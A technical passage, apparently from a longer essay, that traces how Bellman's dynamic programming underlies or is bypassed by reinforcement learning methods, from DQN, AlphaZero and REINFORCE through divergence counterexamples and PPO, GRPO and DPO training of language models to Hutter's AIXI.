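A programmer who had never heard of Bellman could have built TD-Gammon. Sampling and backpropagation did not come from him, and Samuel and Sutton had reached the TD rule largely without him. Dynamic programming did provide an explanation of what the network was approximating and a fairer standard for judging its speed. Reinforcement learning was deservedly known as slow compared with supervised learning, but TD-Gammon's million games were fast compared with dynamic programming, which would have needed a thousand years for a single sweep through backgammon's states.

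### From value iteration to Atari and from policy iteration to AlphaZero

Dynamic programming has a stronger claim to the deep Q-network (DQN), which the company DeepMind used to learn 49 Atari video games from screen images and scores, in work published in 2015. DQN is Q-learning, and so sampled value iteration, with a neural network in place of the table. It adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

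$$\Big(r + \gamma \max_b Q_{\bar\theta}(s',b) - Q_\theta(s,a)\Big)^2,$$

averaged over past transitions that it draws at random from a memory. The bar marks an older copy of the network, which the program holds fixed for thousands of updates. During that time the targets stay still, and the network is learning to match one application of the Bellman equation. When the program replaces the copy, it starts something like the next sweep of value iteration.

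Actor-critic methods do a little of policy iteration's evaluation and improvement at every step. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and shogi, does both on a large scale. Its network suggests moves for a position and predicts the result of the game. During self-play, a tree search improves on the network's suggestions by looking ahead from each position, usually finding better moves. The program then trains the network to suggest the search's moves and to evaluate positions by predicting how the games ended. Bertsekas classes this as approximate policy iteration.

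TD learning is the part of reinforcement learning that looks most like Bellman's equation, yet AlphaGo, AlphaZero and their successor MuZero do not use it on board games, as Park (2025) points out in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*. Their networks learn values from the final results, as Michie's matchboxes did. Only the search passes estimates back from later positions to earlier ones.

### An algorithm that does not need Bellman

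Ronald Williams, who had also helped to introduce backpropagation, published a method in 1992 called REINFORCE. It is the basic policy gradient method, and its derivation makes no use of the Bellman equation. Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights, $\tau$ a complete sequence of states and actions, and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. The policy's average total reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

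To improve the policy, the learner needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises it fastest. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a sequence is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the world's probabilities for the next states. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the world's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. This leaves

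$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The learner can therefore run its policy, record the total reward, and make each action it took more likely in proportion to that reward. It needs no model or value function, and the state doesn't need to have the Markov property.

REINFORCE's weakness is that its updates are noisy. Suppose the factory owner repairs a worn machine 30 per cent of the time, and her policy has one weight, the log-odds of repairing. A sequence that starts with a repair earns 10 in total, and one that starts with another day's work earns 6. After a repair, REINFORCE pushes the weight up by $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, and after a day's work it pushes it down by $0.3 \times 6 = 1.8$ (both multiplied by the step size). The average push is 0.84 upwards, which is the right direction, but seven times in ten the update makes the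 worse action more likely.

Subtracting the average total, 7.2, from each total changes the push after a repair to $0.7 \times 2.8 = 1.96$ and the push after a day's work to $-0.3 \times (-1.2) = 0.36$. Both pushes now favour repair, and the expected push is still 0.84. Because 7.2 is the value of the worn state under the current policy, a critic can learn to estimate it. This brings value functions back into policy gradient methods, where they reduce noise. The critic can learn by TD or simply by averaging the totals.

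According to Park, REINFORCE and its descendants now dominate the training of language models by reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming supplied the targets for one large family of algorithms and the cycle of evaluation and improvement for another, while a third family uses only some of its ideas. In all three, the methods that made large problems feasible came from outside dynamic programming.

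### How learning can diverge

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a table with an entry for every state and action, and no computer could hold one for backgammon. When an approximation replaces the table, the estimates can grow without limit. Sutton and Barto give an example with two states that share a single weight $w$. The learner estimates the value of the first as $w$ and of the second as $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, and there are no rewards, so $w = 0$ would be correct.

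Suppose that $w$ starts at 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The target for the first state is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the TD error is 8 and the learner raises $w$ to 10.8. But this also raises the estimate for the second state, to 21.6. The next time the error is 8.64, and $w$ rises to about 11.66. Each update has the form

$$w \leftarrow [\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,]\,w,$$

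which here means growth of 8 per cent a time. After a hundred updates $w$ is about 22,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it, as long as the discount factor is above 0.5.

With a table, the first state's estimate would have settled at 18 and the second's would have stayed the same. Updating the second state as well would also have prevented the growth. If the second state ends the episode, its target is 0, and one update of each state takes $w$ from 10 to 6.48. The growth occurs when the learner keeps updating the first state without the second. This can happen in off-policy learning, where the data come from a different policy from the one being learned about. If the other policy always leaves the second state by an action that the learner's own policy would never take, those steps produce no updates.

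Learning can become unstable when it combines function approximation (estimating values with a limited number of weights), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three can prevent the instability.

Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy found a similar example that diverges even when the learner performs a full Bellman sweep and then fits the result as closely as it can, so crude updates are not needed for divergence. In this version, the second state leads back to itself 95 per cent of the time and otherwise ends the episode. Starting from estimates of 10 and 20, a sweep gives 18 and 17.1. This reduces the largest error from 20 to 18, in line with the contraction argument. But no choice of $w$ can produce 18 and 17.1, because the second estimate has to be twice the first. The closest fit, by least squares, is $w = 10.44$,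 which gives estimates of 10.44 and 20.88 and raises the largest error above its value before the sweep.

Leemon Baird had published another counterexample in 1995. It has seven states and eight weights, so the learner can represent the correct values exactly, and every reward is again zero. The weights still diverge for any positive step size, even if each small update uses exact averages over the next states instead of samples. They converge if the only change is that the learner updates each state in proportion to how often its own policy would visit it. Dynamic programming sweeps over all states regardless of the policy, so Bellman and Dreyfus's 1959 plan to store value functions as polynomials could in principle have failed in the same way.

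### What later work restored

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD learning converges with linear function approximation, in which the estimate is a weighted sum of features, if the data come from the policy being evaluated. The mean squared error of the result is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest that the features allow, or ten times at a discount factor of 0.9. Researchers later developed gradient-TD methods for off-policy data, which have robust convergence properties and need roughly twice the computation of TD learning.

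Gradient-TD methods minimize only the part of the Bellman error, the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, that the chosen features can represent. Sutton and Barto show that a learner with limited features may be unable to do more. Suppose one process has a state that pays +1 or −1 at random, with equal probability. Another has two states that look identical to the learner, one of which always pays +1 and the other always −1. The two processes can be arranged to produce exactly the same stream of data, so the learner cannot tell which one it is in, however much data it sees. Yet estimating every value as zero satisfies the Bellman equation in the first process and violates it in the second.

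In continuous problems, the Bellman equation can have a wrong solution as well as the correct one. In *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, Bradtke studied a standard control problem in which states and actions are real numbers and costs grow with their squares. He described a form of policy iteration that learns Q-values without a model and provably finds the optimal controller. Plain Q-learning, however, could settle on the wrong solution. The uniqueness argument for a finite MDP does not apply here, because the possible costs have no upper limit. In his one-dimensional example, the correct solution gives a controller that shrinks a disturbance to about 41 per cent of its size at each step, while the wrong one gives a controller that multiplies it by 2.7. The wrong solution also assigns a negative total cost to a system whose costs are never negative.

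Newer theory often rules out these problems by assumption. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* criticizes much of it for relying on "completeness", roughly the condition that applying the Bellman equation to any value function the learner can represent produces another function it can represent. The two-state example violates this condition at the first sweep. There was still a gap between proofs and experiments in September 2026, when *Limiting-Kernel Q(λ)* (Ok, Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues, 2026) proved that its new method converges in finite MDPs and then tested it on simulated robots with continuous states.

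Dynamic programming therefore gave reinforcement learning few guarantees. The proofs for tabular methods did not guarantee that DQN would work. But as of 2018, Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the learner mostly chose the actions it estimated to be best, although nobody had proved that it could not.

### Does value-based learning scale?

Language models have reliably improved with larger networks and more data. Value-based reinforcement learning, which includes DQN, has improved less reliably. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) noted that adding parameters could make it perform worse. They got better results by having the network classify values into ranges instead of predicting a number.

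Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*. They varied how many updates a learner makes for each new piece of data. More updates reduced the data needed to reach a given score but increased the computation. Both relationships followed simple curves that correctly predicted results outside the range used to fit them. The models were fairly small, and the learners could always collect fresh data.

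In a follow-up, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found that small networks got worse on unseen data when each update averaged over more transitions, while large networks did not. To find the cause, they trained a second network only to copy the first one's targets. When a small network had produced the targets, even a large copier did badly. The main cause was therefore poor targets, a problem that bootstrapping creates.

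Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, asked whether more data lets a learner solve harder tasks, rather than just the same tasks more efficiently. They generated up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount, for four tasks in which simulated robots move cubes, solve button puzzles or walk through a maze. None of four standard methods, trained only on this data, solved all the tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the one with eight cubes. Using a network with 591 million parameters did not fix this. Shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which the learner has to pass values back, helped much more, but still no method mastered all four tasks.

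Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give a simple reason why length matters. Take a chain of $H$ steps without discounting or randomness, and let $e_k$ be the amount by which the estimate at step $k$ differs from the reward plus the next estimate. The total error at step $t$ is then exactly

$$\epsilon_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} e_k.$$

If each $e_k$ is 0.1, the first of a thousand estimates is wrong by 100. If the errors have random signs, it is typically wrong by about 3. The learner measures only the individual errors, so training can appear to be going well while the early values are badly wrong. Park and colleagues observed this in a test where DQN had to learn a long sequence of correct actions. A version that used 64 steps of data before bootstrapping had TD errors similar to those of ordinary DQN, but its values were much more accurate.

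When a learner follows the data for longer, it inherits the mistakes of whoever produced the data. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if the learner estimates that action to be at least as good as the best of several alternatives. Their method succeeded 74 per cent of the time across six groups of simulated tasks, against 49 per cent for the best ordinary TD method they tried. With only the check removed, it performed worst of all the methods on average. Even with the check, 77 per cent of the targets still reached only one step ahead, so the gain came from choosing which ones to extend.

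Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) found that ordinary TD learning did not reliably benefit from larger batches of separate transitions, while the paper's own method improved steadily with longer stretches of experience. *TQL* (2026) studies the use of transformers, the networks behind language models, as value functions. It attributes their poor scaling in this role to a collapse in how they distribute attention over their inputs, and proposes a fix.

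These results are compatible with those of Rybkin and colleagues, who predicted the resources needed for tasks that value-based methods can already learn. On long tasks with fixed data, Park's 2025 verdict of "not yet" still looks about right, though the methods are improving quickly. He works on off-policy learning himself and hopes to be proved wrong. At the time, he knew of no real-world success of one-step TD learning on the scale of AlphaGo or language models, and he asked readers for examples.

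### Bertsekas and Newton's method

Bertsekas argues that AlphaZero and TD-Gammon owe much of their strength to looking ahead during play, and that this lookahead is a step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation.

Newton's method solves a nonlinear equation by replacing the curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving the resulting linear equation. For the Bellman optimality equation, the tangent at a guess is the linear equation for the policy that looks best one step ahead under that guess, and its solution is that policy's true value. A player who chooses moves by looking one step ahead from rough estimates therefore achieves the value that a Newton step would produce, without calculating it.

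In the factory, two sweeps of value iteration left an error of 40.8, and a third removes only a tenth of it. But an owner who looks one day ahead using the poor estimates from the second sweep will repair her worn machine, which is optimal, so she earns as much as she would with exact values. The starting estimates still matter, because if she looks one day ahead from estimates of zero, she will never repair.

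This explains how a network too inaccurate to play well by itself can support an excellent player, and it implies that Bellman's equation plays a larger part in AlphaZero than the absence of TD learning suggests. But Bertsekas published his book on it in 2022, about thirty years after TD-Gammon, so the explanation came after the fact. Looking ahead also requires a model, which is available for board games but not for most of the world. Bertsekas writes that no method is guaranteed to work on even most new problems, but that there are enough methods to give a reasonable chance that one will work.

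## How much does reinforcement learning on language models rely on Bellman equations?

In text generation, the model of the world that dynamic programming needs doesn't have to be learned. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of treating this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state with probability 1. The reward is zero until the answer ends, when a program checks it or another network scores it. Since every answer ends, developers usually set the discount factor to 1.

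If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of an unfinished answer is the chance that the language model will go on to get it right. The Bellman equation for a language model $\pi$ is

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, v_\pi(sa),$$

where $sa$ is the text $s$ with the token $a$ added. (If $a$ ends the answer, the reward takes the place of $v_\pi(sa)$.) All the chance in this equation comes from the language model's own choices.

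Dynamic programming can't sweep through every possible text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different texts of 100 tokens. It also loses one of its usual advantages, which is reusing work when different paths reach the same state. Many routes to Boston pass through Chicago, so a planner can work out the best route from Chicago once and use it for all of them. But when the state is the whole text, only one path leads to each state, so different paths can't share this work.

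### Treating the whole answer as one action

One can also treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the complete answer $y$ as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. This is like the gambler's choice between levers, except that every prompt brings a new set of levers. The episode ends after one action, so the Bellman equation has no next-state term and the value of an answer is its reward, $q(x,y) = r(x,y)$. Researchers still use this formulation for its simplicity, for example in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026).

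The two formulations give the same update in REINFORCE, because REINFORCE weights every token by the same total reward. The choice between them matters only if an algorithm estimates values for unfinished answers. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that these estimates are unnecessary, because only finished answers earn a reward.

The single-action view fits less well when a language model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results over dozens of turns. Part of the text then comes from the outside world, so the transitions are no longer certain or known.

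### PPO and generalized advantage estimation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. At first, developers mostly trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The actor is the language model, and the critic is usually a second network of about the same size. To keep updates small, PPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction.

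How hard PPO pushes a token depends on its advantage, which is the value of choosing that token minus the value of the text before it. PPO estimates this with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tested on simulated walking robots. GAE adds up the critic's TD errors from the current step onwards:

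$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At 0 the estimate uses only the next TD error, which keeps noise low but biases the estimate when the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues regarded this bias as worse than noise because collecting more data does not remove it.

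Now set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. If the answer ends at step $T$ with a total reward of $R$, and nothing has value after the end, then

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \big[\, r_k + V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k) \,\big] = R - V(s_t).$$

Every later value is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. This leaves the final reward minus a baseline, as in the improved version of REINFORCE.

Suppose a language model works through a problem in three steps and gets the right answer. The critic estimates its chance of success as 0.5 at the start, 0.4 after the first step and 0.8 after the second.

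| Step | Critic's estimate before the step | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, PPO discourages the first step because the critic's estimate fell after it. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO encourages the first step because the final answer was correct. If the critic's estimate was accurate, $\lambda = 0$ assigns credit better, but otherwise the language model learns to avoid a good step.

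The critic can also learn from final rewards alone by ordinary supervised learning. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ throughout therefore uses a value function without bootstrapping.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. A critic as large as the language model takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one earns a reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ is

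$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

Take a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the language model would learn nothing from the question. (A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, which would give 0.75 and −0.25 here.)

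The group's average reward estimates the value of the prompt, but GRPO has no estimate for any later state. If a correct answer contains a mistake that the language model later corrected, GRPO rewards the mistake as much as the correction. Michie's matchboxes had the same limitation, but their games lasted only a handful of moves, while an answer can have thousands of tokens.

In DeepSeek's experiment, which used 64 answers per question, GRPO raised a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of open models largely abandoned critics after that.

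### Were critics useless or badly trained?

Two papers from 2024 had already given reasons to doubt that critics are useful. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a language model with PPO on human preferences, using four values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. PPO earned more reward the less it bootstrapped, and did best at $\lambda = 1$. Basic policy gradient methods also beat PPO on every combination of model and dataset the researchers tried. They argued that a pretrained language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are much less noisy than those of a robot controller that starts from random weights. They concluded that reducing the noise further by bootstrapping isn't worth the bias it adds.

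Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic on mathematical problems and found that it ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. They then replaced the critic with sampling. Because the transitions are known, they could feed any unfinished answer back to the language model, let it finish several times and average the rewards. If two of nine attempts succeed starting from just before a step, and eight of nine starting from just after it, the step has an advantage of about 0.67. This method, VinePPO, gave better results than PPO and GRPO and reached their best scores in as little as a third of the time.

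Both papers conclude that PPO's critics were not helping much, but they differ on whether it is worth estimating values for unfinished answers. This is probably due in part to their tasks, since one step can decide whether a mathematical solution succeeds, while a chatbot's reply seldom depends on a single sentence. VinePPO's success suggests that accurate values help in mathematics, but it estimates them by Monte Carlo sampling, without bootstrapping.

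ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) brought the critic back and identified two faults in how others had trained it. Developers often started the critic from the reward model, which had learned to score only finished answers. They also commonly set $\lambda$ to 0.95. The weight of the final reward then shrinks by 5 per cent per token, falling to $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ at 100 tokens before the end, so on long answers the critic was learning almost entirely from its own estimates.

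VAPO first trains the critic on final rewards from a fixed policy, and it keeps $\lambda = 1$ for the critic afterwards. For the language model, it adjusts $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, a setting later researchers used, the final reward keeps about half its weight at the first token however long the answer is. VAPO scored 60.4 on a 2024 mathematics contest, while ordinary PPO scored 5 and the best critic-free method with the same base model scored about 50. The critic may not account for all of the improvement, because VAPO also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers. More importantly for the role of Bellman equations, the ByteDance researchers repaired the critic largely by making it bootstrap less.

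In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a critic on bootstrapped targets with $\lambda = 0.99$. The critic soon seemed to predict its targets almost perfectly, but the language model's training was unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so matching them was easy and was weak evidence that it could predict the real rewards. Training the critic on final rewards instead made learning more stable. Their full method also keeps the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards. With one answer per question, it matched or beat a group method that used 16 answers per question and the same total number of answers.

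Even an improved critic may fail to track how the value changes within an answer, which is supposed to be the reason for using one. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO's critics distinguish between different answers but have this problem, which it calls value flattening. If $V(s_t)$ hardly changes during an answer, then $R - V(s_t)$ is nearly the same for every token, much as in GRPO.

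### Long agent tasks

The choice matters more for agents, because a single attempt at a task can be slow and expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GRPO for a research agent, on the grounds that the value of "having read 3 papers and written partial code" is hard to predict.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a critic instead of GRPO's group average. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and by then the language model has changed, so the faster attempts are out of date. Their method, SAO, makes one attempt per task and learns from it as soon as it ends. Without a group to average over, SAO needs a good critic, so it updates the critic twice for every update of the language model.

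They also changed the TD error at the points where the agent reads a tool's output. Ordinary GAE would compare the value at the end of a command with the value at the first token of the output, which the language model did not write. SAO skips the output and uses

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{start of next action}) - V(\text{end of this action}).$$

This is one of the few cases in current language-model training where researchers improved a method by working directly on a Bellman target.

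On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0 to 29.8 per cent. GRPO with the same limits on its updates reached 27.0. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, results on their reasoning tasks were decent but clearly worse. Z.AI, a Chinese company, used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open 750-billion-parameter model.

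*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) likewise found that methods with a critic needed less data than methods without one. It also found that the average reward of eight attempts was a poor estimate of the value of an unfinished answer.

Wei and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models, and varied the batch size, which is the number of attempts used for each update. A larger batch averages out noise but leaves a critic's bias unchanged, so critics should help most when batches are small. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computing time. They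 trained each terminal agent only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but experiments on mathematics and simulated control showed the same pattern.

They also separated the value of having a critic from the value of bootstrapping. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and PPO with light bootstrapping scored within 0.004 of each other at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the critic's benefit there came from its use as a baseline. Heavy bootstrapping was still among the most efficient options for mathematics with very small batches, so its bias seems worth accepting only when data are scarce.

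### Bellman equations without a critic

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or a critic. Its inventors derived it by treating the whole answer as one action. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived it again from the Bellman equation, treating each token as an action.

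They started from a common feature of training on human feedback, a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With this penalty, the optimal policy chooses tokens at random, with probabilities

$$\pi_*(a \mid s) = e^{(q_*(s,a) - v_*(s))/\beta}, \qquad v_*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{q_*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The formula for $v_*$ is a softened maximum. If two tokens have values 1 and 0, it gives 1.31 when $\beta = 1$ and almost exactly 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. A language model already computes its probabilities this way, from scores called logits, one for each token. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that the logits of any language model are the optimal action values for some reward function.

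The Bellman equation for this problem is

$$q_*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + v_*(sa).$$

Solving it for the reward and adding up over a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ makes the intermediate values cancel again:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = v_*(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The term $v_*(x)$ is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares them. DPO can therefore learn from the probabilities of the two answers alone, without computing a value or a TD error.

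The derivation implies that searching for likely continuations under a DPO-trained model amounts to searching for valuable ones, and a simple search of this kind did improve the model's answers. But the claim about logits holds for every language model, even one with random weights, because a suitable reward function always exists. The claim therefore cannot show that a particular model has learned accurate long-term values or is pursuing a reward.

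*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) goes further and trains a language model to satisfy a Bellman equation. The basic idea is old: measure the difference between the two sides of the equation, square it and reduce it. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), which applies the newer method to arithmetic, describes why this usually fails. When the next state is random, a sampled difference $X$ is noisy, and

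$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = (\mathbb{E}[X])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(X).$$

The goal is to reduce only the first term, but the learner can also lower the total by choosing wrong values that vary less between possible next states. Avoiding this requires two independent samples of what follows the same action, and a second one is rarely available. In text generation, the action determines the next state, so the variance is zero and the problem doesn't arise.

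The 2025 method adds up the differences over the whole answer before squaring, so it needs only the final reward $R$. In Rafailov and colleagues' notation, the sum is

$$v(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - R.$$

The values of all unfinished answers cancel again, leaving only the value of the prompt. The Bellman equation justifies the method, but the loss that the language model is trained to reduce could be written down by treating the whole answer as a single action.

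### What developers use, and what is missing

DeepSeek has stayed with GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with it. To combine their skills, DeepSeek replaced a later stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all of its improvement to better data and practice environments. Z.AI trained GLM-5.2 with a critic, so two major developers of open models disagree about whether to learn a value function. Developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their methods.

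Language-model training uses the value function more than any other part of Bellman's theory, mainly as a baseline. His equation for a fixed policy directly affects training only when $\lambda$ is below 1, and researchers have been moving $\lambda$ towards 1 as answers get longer. The token-level MDP mostly describes the problem. GRPO uses its notation but would work the same way without defining unfinished answers as states.

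Watkins took the maximum over actions from Bellman to make Q-learning. PPO, GRPO and SAO don't use it, and it appears only in softened form in the derivations of DPO and the Bellman residual method. These methods improve a policy gradually from what it already does, without estimating the value of the best next token. Researchers have tried Q-learning on language models, but *Q-SFT* (2024) points out that pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token, which is very different from predicting future reward. Developers therefore usually have to add new outputs for the values and train them from scratch.

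## What is AIXI, and in what sense is it a Bellman agent?

AIXI is an ideal agent for a world about which it knows nothing in advance. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) that the main idea is to replace the environment's unknown probabilities in the Bellman equations with Ray Solomonoff's universal distribution. The slides for a later talk, *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, summarize this as "Solomonoff + Bellman = Universal Artificial Intelligence".

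### Histories in place of states

The state in an MDP has to contain everything that affects the future. An agent in an unknown world cannot tell what that includes, so Hutter used the whole history as the state. At step $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The history $h$ lists every action and percept so far, so it has the Markov property.

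Suppose for now that the agent knows the environment's probabilities $\mu$ and lives for $m$ steps. The Bellman equation over histories is

$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_{o,r} \mu(o,r \mid h,a)\,\big[\,r + V(h\,a\,o\,r)\,\big],$$

where $h\,a\,o\,r$ is the history with one more step added, and the value is zero after step $m$. There is no discount factor because the lifetime is finite. Substituting the equation into itself once for every remaining step gives

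$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [\,r_k + \dots + r_m\,]\; \mu(o_k r_k \dots o_m r_m \mid h, a_k \dots a_m).$$

This calculation, which alternates between maxima and averages, is called expectimax. The alternation lets the agent base each action on the percepts it has received by then. Samuel's checkers program worked back through a similar tree, but it took the minimum at the opponent's turns, where expectimax takes an average.

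With histories as states, the Bellman equation still defines the right action for AIXI, but it loses most of its practical use because a history never recurs. The same is true of an unfinished text as a language model adds to it. With two actions and four possible percepts, a tree of fifty steps has about $10^{45}$ branches. Hutter found the unrolled formula more natural than the recursive one.

### The Solomonoff prior

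The agent does not know $\mu$, so Hutter replaced it with a mixture of all the environments that a computer program could generate. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, and the shortest keep the most. An alternative definition mixes probability distributions instead of programs. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the two definitions agree up to a constant factor for sequence prediction.

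Solomonoff devised this prior for prediction, where it works well. If some program generates a sequence of bits, a predictor using the prior makes a number of errors that is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. That length depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most a constant to the bound.

Putting the prior into expectimax gives AIXI:

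$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [\,r_k + \dots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $k$ is the present step, $m$ is the last one, and the square brackets contain the total reward from now on. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. The final sum covers every program $q$ that outputs exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m$ when given the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$.

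The formula has no separate step for learning. The percepts in the final sum include those the agent has already received, so the sum excludes any program that would have produced different ones. This is Bayes's theorem without the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1, because that division would not change which action the agent chooses.

AIXI is thus Bellman and Kalaba's 1959 adaptive construction with a universal prior. Hutter didn't have to add the agent's beliefs to the state, because the history and the prior determine them. Bellman and Kalaba had reduced the beliefs to two counts to make computation possible. Hutter left them unrestricted, which makes AIXI incomputable.

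### Two levers and a trap

Suppose the agent pulls one of two levers at each of two steps, and only two programs exist. In the first environment, whose program is 2 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0.4. In the second, whose program is 3 bits long, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 1. Pulling either lever once reveals which environment it is, so the agent always gets 1 on the second pull.

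| Environment | Program length | Weight | Total if left first | Total if right first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever better | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| Right lever better | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.625 | 0.6 |

The agent starts with the left lever. If it pays nothing, the first program drops out and the agent switches to the right.

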